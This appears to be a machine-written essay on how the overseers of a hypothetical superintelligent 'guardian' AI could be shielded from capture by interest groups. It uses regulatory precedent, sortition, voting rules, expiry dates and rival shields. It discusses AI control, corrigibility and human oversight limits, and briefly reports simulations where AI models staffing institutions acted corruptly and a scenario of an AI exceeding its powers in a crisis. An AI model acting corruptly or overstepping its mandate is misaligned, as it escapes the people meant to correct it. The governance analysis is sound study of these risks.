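An interest group that fails to win over a regulator may ask a politician to replace her. To make this harder, Congress long allowed the president to remove the heads of many American agencies only for a reason such as neglect of duty. Some agencies also reserve seats for the opposition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, typically had three commissioners from the president's party and two from the other.

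Inspectors general guard against capture from inside a government department. They investigate waste and misconduct there and report to Congress as well as to the department's head. The Interior Department's inspector general exposed the gifts to oil inspectors at Lake Charles.

Job protection also shields officials whom an industry has already captured. American utility commissioners seem to have kept electricity prices lower when politicians could remove them, which supports allowing dismissal. The best rule therefore depends on whether the official or the politician is more likely to serve an interest group.

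These protections can disappear quickly. In January 2025, four days after his second inauguration, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Interior Department. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge found that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

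In March 2025 Trump also fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The ABA Journal reports that he gave no cause and that the firings were part of a wider effort to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court then let Trump keep her out of office while it considered the case. BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's warning that he might "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence".

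On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not prevent a president from removing FTC commissioners at will. It also explicitly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 91-year-old precedent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

The ruling leaves some institutions outside the president's control. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts named the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of bodies that do not necessarily exercise executive power. In a separate case, the Court did not let Trump remove Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. He had accused her of possibly making false statements on mortgage agreements, according to *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's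 Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

The status of other agencies is now in doubt. Texas Standard reports that Trump has also fired Democratic members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Merit Systems Protection Board matters for detecting capture because it hears appeals from federal employees who say they lost their jobs for exposing wrongdoing. An inspector who doubts that the board would protect her has less reason to report a colleague's misconduct.

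None of this proves capture, since a president can dismiss officials for his own reasons. The ruling can also be defended on democratic grounds, because voters can punish a president for what his agencies do, whereas few of them could name an FTC commissioner. It also lets a president remove commissioners who have grown too close to an industry.

But the ruling also means that an industry can change an agency's leadership by persuading one person, the president. The two Democrats whom Trump fired were the FTC commissioners with the most to gain politically from publicising any favour to his allies. The Court did not have to find that they had done anything wrong. A guardian's charter might protect the overseers and their inspectors just as firmly, but the protection would last only as long as the people who interpreted the charter agreed with it.

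### Citizens chosen by lot

All of these checks rely on professionals, whom an interest group can identify and court for years. The political theorist Samuel Bagg argues for using sortition, the selection of people by lottery, to guard against capture by elites. He is wary of having a randomly chosen assembly write laws, which many supporters of sortition want because such an assembly would resemble the public. Its members would depend on staff and experts to set the agenda and explain the issues, which would give powerful groups many ways to steer them. Bagg prefers to give panels of ordinary citizens a narrower job, such as judging whether officials have favoured an interest group.

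Choosing reviewers by lottery makes it hard to prepare a bribe. If a court drew 25 citizens the day before they reviewed the decision on the DNA printer, the company would not have time to befriend them. Most would return to jobs outside biology, so an offer of work in the industry would tempt few of them. The company would also struggle to build a reputation for rewarding lenient panels, because almost nobody serves twice.

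If one citizen in ten would side with the company whatever the evidence, the chance that such people would form a majority of 25 citizens chosen by lottery is about one in six million. But if four in ten already believed the company's advertising, the chance that believers would form a majority would be about 15 per cent. A lottery therefore protects very well against a few corrupt people, but much less well against a mistaken belief that many people share.

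Critics doubt that random selection would reduce capture. The political scientists Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick point out that people who never face re-election have less reason to resist an interest group. Bagg's panels would partly avoid this problem because they would be brief and have little power to sell. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that under a lottery, everyone else is expected to defer to a few strangers they did not choose and cannot remove. Her objection is strongest when a panel makes the final decision, and weaker when the panel can only expose a problem and send the decision back.

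Real citizens' panels have mostly advised on policy, so their record offers little evidence about capture. In Ireland, a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion much more widely. The following year, 66 per cent of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. The panel evidently stayed close to public opinion, but no industry stood to gain or lose billions from its advice.

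France's climate convention is a better comparison, because airlines, carmakers and farmers all had a lot at stake. In 2020 its 150 citizens produced 149 proposals, many of them strict. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on without a filter, but he rejected three immediately, and the government and parliament later weakened or dropped many others. The citizens had been willing to impose costs on powerful industries, but those industries could then lobby the ministers and legislators who decided what to keep.

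California's civil grand juries come closer to Bagg's idea. Every year, each county appoints a group of residents, usually 19, to investigate its local government. Most courts draw the final names by lot, but often from people who volunteered or were nominated by a judge. A year of poorly paid work also attracts people with a lot of free time, so the jurors are not a random sample of the county. Officials have to reply to the findings but do not have to follow the recommendations.

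A panel reviewing a guardian's overseers would find its material harder to understand than a county jury does. Jurors can visit a jail or go through a town's accounts, but the panel could not check a guardian's analysis of a virus that nobody had yet made. Someone would have to explain the analysis, and if the overseers' staff chose that person, a company could sway the review by influencing the staff instead of the panel.

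## Which safeguards could protect the overseers of a guardian?

The safeguards that keep a bank examiner or a pollution auditor honest depend partly on the institutions around them. Judging by the agencies discussed so far, they rely on four conditions:

- an outside enforcer, meaning someone with power over the officials who does not depend on them, such as the prosecutors who convicted the oil regulator Donald Howard
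- results that outsiders can judge, as when engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings
- a chance to replace the officials, or their whole agency, after a failure, as Japan did after Fukushima
- rivals, meaning other authorities that people can turn to or compare with the first one, as economists compared the Civil Aeronautics Board's fares with fares on flights it did not regulate

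Nobody has tested whether these are the right four. They are an inference from a small number of institutions.

The first condition requires more than an observer. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of AI companies, attributes the success of bank supervision to three features: the bank does not pay its supervisor, the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and she can freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator who only has a desk at an AI company has none of these. Some bank supervisors lack the first feature, since American states charge the banks they examine.

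A guardian could weaken all four conditions. If it obeyed only the overseers, no police force could arrest them against their wishes. A year without a catastrophe would look the same whether or not the guardian's bans had been necessary. After a real failure, there might be nobody left to appoint new overseers. A guardian that kept every other mind below a fixed level of capability would also have no rivals.

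This table shows which conditions each safeguard needs.

| Safeguard | Outside enforcer | Results outsiders can judge | Chance to replace overseers | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off periods | Yes | No | No | No |
| High pay with monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rotation and term limits | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Independent auditors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Watchdogs and citizens' panels | Yes | Yes | No | No |
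| The guardian as auditor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Narrow mandate | The guardian itself | No | No | No |
| Several bodies with vetoes | The guardian itself | No | No | Yes |
| Expiry date | The guardian itself | Yes | Yes | No |

The remedies with the best evidence are all in the first five rows, and they all need an outside enforcer. The guardian could enforce those in the last three rows itself, because its founders could write the rules in advance. For example, it could refuse any order that lacked a second signature. A cooling-off period would be harder to enforce, since someone would have to judge whether an ambassador's post was a reward for leniency. Preventing the overseers from changing a rule would also prevent them from correcting any mistakes in it.

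### Checks that fail together

Governments usually rely on several safeguards at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this depends on rulers and ruled having roughly comparable minds, an assumption that political theorists have not had to state.

He imagines a superintelligence with authority over a limited field, such as monitoring existential risks. National governments keep all their other powers, humans may suspend or replace the AI, and they must periodically renew its mandate. He also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He then asks whether it meets six conditions, each of which he considers necessary:

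| Condition | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can follow and accept the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and theorists would need new ideas to fix it |
| Accountability | It explains its decisions and faces penalties for bad ones | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can contest its power, even if it never abuses that power | Fails, and theorists would need new ideas to fix it |
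| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better institutions might fix it |
| Resilience | Everything else keeps working if it breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might fix it |

The four failures are structural, meaning they would persist however engineers built the AI. Rost also claims that three of the conditions, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly and still answer to a legislature that can judge whether it met its inflation target and replace its leaders, so one check can be weak while the others still work. But all three conditions require people who can evaluate what the AI does, so all three would fail if its thinking were far beyond theirs. The other three conditions fail for separate reasons.

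An obvious objection is that the test is rigged, because it comes from democratic theory, which expects citizens to understand their rulers, and so was bound to reject a ruler nobody can understand. Rost replies that the same test gives mixed results for existing institutions, such as the European Commission and a sentencing algorithm in Wisconsin. This shows that the test can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could pass it. He also admits that the verdict on legitimacy would be less severe if the AI's reasoning turned out to be merely hidden and better tools could reveal it. He runs an organisation that studies this kind of governance, so he has a professional interest in the problem.

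His paper is about an AI that outgrows its overseers, but its argument also applies to capture by interest groups. Suppose an overseer permits the DNA printer and publishes a two-page summary of the guardian's analysis, which runs to millions of steps. An auditor, a campaign group and a citizens' panel all review her decision, but none of them can follow the full analysis, so they all rely on the summary. A company that influenced the summary would get past all three safeguards at once.

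Researchers are trying to help weaker minds supervise stronger ones, for instance by giving the weaker side more computing power or by having two capable AIs debate in front of it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that these methods might not scale to superhuman systems. It adds that people's thinking speed, expertise and attention limit what they could ever control.

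Suppose an interest group has a 20 per cent chance of capturing each member of a board of nine overseers, and that capturing one makes it no easier to capture another. The group then has only a 2 per cent chance of capturing a majority. If the overseers share weaknesses, that chance could be much higher.

Now suppose that half of all possible boards recruit from a profession that depends on the interest group, which gives the group a 40 per cent chance of capturing each member. The other half have no such ties and no risk of capture. The average overseer still has a 20 per cent chance of capture, but the group now controls a majority 13 per cent of the time. Anyone who examined overseers one by one would find the same average risk in both cases.

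Adding overseers helps much less when they share a weakness. With 25 overseers, the chance of a captured majority falls to about one in 2,700 if the risks are independent, but only to about 8 per cent if they are shared. Founders would do better to recruit overseers from different professions and countries and give them separate sources of advice.

### A mandate with little to sell

The founders could also give the overseers less to decide, which would leave interest groups with less at stake, as Laffont and Tirole would expect. If the overseers had been unable to grant exemptions, the vaccine consortium in the earlier story would have failed at its first step.

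*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a blog post by an AI alignment researcher, describes a superintelligence with this sort of limited task. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea of a night-watchman state, which does little more than protect people from violence and theft. The AI version would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences it could not trust. It would leave ordinary murders to national police forces.

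Later in the proposal, however, the AI's task grows to include preventing premature claims to outer space, AI-enforced authoritarian rule and "underhanded negotiation tactics". Somebody has to decide which tactics are underhanded, and the post suggests a panel that would interpret the rules much as courts interpret statutes. Its members would be overseers who could sell their rulings. Alternatively, the AI could simulate a panel and follow the agreement its members would have reached. Nobody could bribe the simulated members, but somebody would still have to choose whom to simulate. One reader objected that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even though people without a stake in the dispute have always been available.

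An interest group could also get its exemption before the launch. The post accepts, with regret, that China might join only if the rules made an exception for an invasion of Taiwan. If the overseers had no power to grant exemptions, every government and company that wanted one would have more to gain from the founding negotiations.

Rost describes three ways a narrow mandate could grow and suggests a safeguard against each. Legislatures might give the AI more work because it did the first job so well, so he suggests a rigid constitution. In a crisis, the AI might exceed its powers and win approval afterwards because it succeeded, so he suggests writing crisis rules in advance. Problems also overlap, which gives an AI that guards against pandemics some reason to take an interest in farming and air travel. For this he suggests an independent judge of the mandate's boundaries. The judge would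 also need protection from capture.

The greatest drawback of a narrow mandate is that it would make early mistakes permanent. Suppose the founders ban 100 techniques and are wrong about five of them. If no one can grant exemptions, patients who need one of those five will never get it, however clear the evidence becomes. The founders would know less about the guardian's work than their successors, so they would very likely make some errors of this kind.

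A reasonable compromise would let the overseers change general rules but not favour a named applicant. A consortium would gain less from the rule "any laboratory with these filters may keep live samples" than from "the consortium may keep live samples", because competitors could buy the filters. The consortium could still lobby for a filter that only it knows how to make. Delaying each change by several years would help, since competitors would have time to notice it and the overseers who made it might have left office by the time it took effect. But this would also delay urgent corrections.

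### Nine overseers with vetoes

A founder who feared that overseers could be captured might require more of them to approve each order. The guardian could enforce this by ignoring any order without enough votes. The next table applies different voting rules to the same nine overseers.

| Votes needed for an order | Captured members can force an order: independent risks | Shared risk | Captured members can block an order: independent risks | Shared risk |
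|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 1.3% | 26% | 38% |
| 9 of 9 | Under 0.01% | 0.01% | 87% | 50% |

If every overseer has a veto, an interest group almost never controls enough of them to issue an order. But it needs only one to block an order, and it has one at least half the time. Suppose the number of people infected with a new virus doubles every three days, and the guardian needs permission to close the laboratory that is leaking it. If one overseer delayed the vote for 30 days, the outbreak would grow to about 1,000 times its size.

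Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, admire the American constitution for setting institutions against one another to prevent tyranny, and they think avoiding much worse risks justifies the loss of speed and efficiency. Their argument is less persuasive for a guardian than for an ordinary government, which can usually survive a delay, because a guardian exists to deal with dangers that may not allow one.

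The founders could set a different threshold for each kind of order. A ban might need only three of the nine votes, so that a single captured overseer could not stop an emergency measure. An exemption might need all nine, which would make it very hard for the consortium to exempt itself. But the consortium could then ban a rival's vaccine with three votes and keep it banned forever with one, by refusing an exemption. Emergency bans would therefore have to lapse after a few weeks unless a majority of the overseers confirmed them.

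Two guardians could also check each other. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* considers an American AI that watches most of the world and a Chinese one that watches the United States and its allies. It leaves open what would happen if the American AI tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese one tried to stop the American AI. The post also considers three systems with separate jobs, one to choose an action, one to check that the rules allow it, and one to carry it out. This avoids such a clash, but whoever interprets the rules for the second system can still block the other two.

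### The guardian as auditor of its overseers

The guardian could trace secret payments and detect when an overseer's rulings start to follow one firm's wishes. It could also remove applicants' names from evidence before the overseer reads it, which would weaken the influence of status and friendship. If the guardian caught nearly every bribe, paying overseers enough to deter bribery would also become affordable.

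But the idea is circular if the overseers can instruct their own auditor. A captured majority could order the guardian to stop monitoring them, or to treat a payment from a foundation as a research grant. The majority could also order an investigation of the honest minority, and with surveillance that thorough, the guardian would probably find something embarrassing about each of them.

The founders could give the guardian a standing instruction to audit the overseers, and prevent any overseer from changing that instruction. The guardian would have to report its findings to somebody else, perhaps to every national government at once, or to the public. Those outsiders would need the power to dismiss an overseer, and the guardian would have to stop obeying anyone they dismissed. Without that power, the outsiders could learn that an overseer had been captured but could not remove her.

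They would also have to define misconduct before they had seen much of it. A bribe is easy to describe, but an overseer who has sincerely adopted an industry's outlook receives no payment that an auditor could trace. The guardian might notice that she trusts one group more than its record justifies. Humans would have to decide whether that is capture or poor judgment, and they could be targeted for capture too.

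There is a little experimental evidence on AI in official roles. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) describes simulations in which AI models staffed institutions. The structure of the institution affected corruption more than the choice of model did, except where a model's results had already reached their limit. Institutions with distributed authority and collective oversight consistently had less corruption. Light safeguards helped in some conditions but did not reliably prevent severe failures. Simulations with existing models are weak evidence about a superintelligence, but these support the view that a well-behaved AI is not enough if the institution around it is badly designed. The paper recommends human oversight of high-impact actions, which still leaves the problem of who oversees the humans.

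An auditor that watched the overseers constantly would hold much private information about them. Peterson and colleagues favour automatic monitoring that reveals nothing to any human until someone crosses a line that everybody agreed on in advance. Their example is Thinthread, a surveillance system at the US National Security Agency that encrypted data about individuals unless a judge found probable cause. The programme ended shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a similar system without those protections eventually replaced it. The technical design did not stop the people in charge from dropping the protections, so a guardian's audit would need a rule that its overseers could not switch off.

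### Who would enforce an expiry date?

An expiry date for the guardian limits how long an interest group can profit from capture and leaves fewer years for the risk of capture to accumulate. But someone has to enforce it. Goertzel relied on the nanny itself to respect its 200-year limit, which would require no outside enforcer as long as the nanny's goals didn't change.

The nanny would hand power to a more intelligent AI, though, not back to humans, and somebody would have to build that AI first. The nanny must also prevent technologies that threaten its work, and a more intelligent AI might look like one. The people who persuaded the nanny to allow the research, or to accept the result as a worthy successor, could choose the next ruler of the world. That influence would be extremely valuable to interest groups, and they would know roughly when to start lobbying for it.

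The date could also be too late. A critic asked Goertzel what would happen if researchers built a safe successor after only 20 years. He agreed that people would have to wait another 180 years and advised patience, since life under the nanny would be pleasant. If an interest group had captured the people who interpreted the nanny's goals, everyone else would be worse off during those 180 years.

Ancient Rome had a human version of this arrangement. In an emergency, the Senate could have a dictator appointed with full authority for at most six months, to preserve the constitution and not to change it. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the system worked because a dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited, his peers expected him to step down, and he would have suffered if he had refused. Later emergency powers often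 outlasted their emergencies. Julius Caesar, who had the army behind him, broke the Roman limit by becoming dictator for life. A guardian's overseers would have a superintelligence behind them, which would be more powerful than an army.

Another possible safeguard is for the guardian to shut down every ten years unless governments vote to renew it. Few governments would dare to vote no in a world full of dangerous technologies, so the vote would put little pressure on captured overseers. But it would let any state whose vote mattered demand an exemption in return for its support.

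It would be safer to let the overseers' authority expire while keeping the guardian running. On a fixed date, the guardian would stop taking orders from the old board and follow its existing instructions until governments appointed a new board. The old board could not extend its own term. Exemptions could also expire. If each lasted five years and every new board had an even chance of refusing to renew a bad one, one bad exemption in eight would last beyond fifteen years. This still requires governments that the interest group has not captured and that can agree on new members before the instructions become dangerously out of date.

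### Protection without a single guardian

All of these designs try to make one very powerful institution safe, but Peterson and colleagues would rather not build it. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought political philosophers had spent too long asking who should rule and should have asked whether there must be a single ruler at all. They argue that if engineers can give the first advanced AI a goal and trust it to obey, engineers can also stop it from taking over and spread the technology among many owners with different aims. Civilisation already contains companies and states that are more capable than any individual, and none of them dominates the rest.

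One proposed defence against physical attack is an "active shield", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. Many automatic systems would watch for weapons and monitor one another, acting together against any that malfunctioned. The design would be public, and every country would switch it on at the same moment. An interest group that captured one country's shield would still face all the others, whereas a single guardian has no rivals.

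The plan would still need overseers, because the shield as a whole would hold what Peterson and colleagues call "an effective monopoly of force", and somebody would have to write its common rules. They also concede that engineers could probably design such systems long before they could build them, and that the first country able to build one might attack before the others caught up. Even a country that wanted peace might strike first out of fear. They see "no simple answer" to this. Their plan also needs very secure computers, which companies have been slow to adopt even though the main techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s.

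Advocates of a guardian answer that a decentralised defence has to succeed everywhere. The 2024 guardian AI proposal holds that a single failure would be final, so one AI must be overwhelmingly stronger than every possible attacker. Goertzel argues that technology keeps making destruction cheaper, and that if the United States gave up a dangerous field, China and Russia would see an opportunity. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* warns that if many small groups had powerful AI, some could commit major acts of bioterrorism.

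Which side is right depends largely on whether the defences overlap. Suppose 100 regions each have their own shield, and each shield has a 0.1 per cent chance of missing a deadly attack in a given year. If each region has only its own shield, at least one attack gets through in about 10 per cent of years. If a second, independent shield covers every region, that falls to about one year in 10,000. But two shields that run the same software have the same problem as the nine overseers, because an attacker who finds one flaw gets past both, and the second shield adds almost nothing.

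Nobody knows how well such shields would work, so it matters whether people could change course later. Countries with separate shields could still agree to build a guardian if the shields proved too weak. But a guardian ordered to prevent rivals would stop anyone from switching to separate shields, unless its founders had allowed for the switch or its overseers agreed to give up their power.
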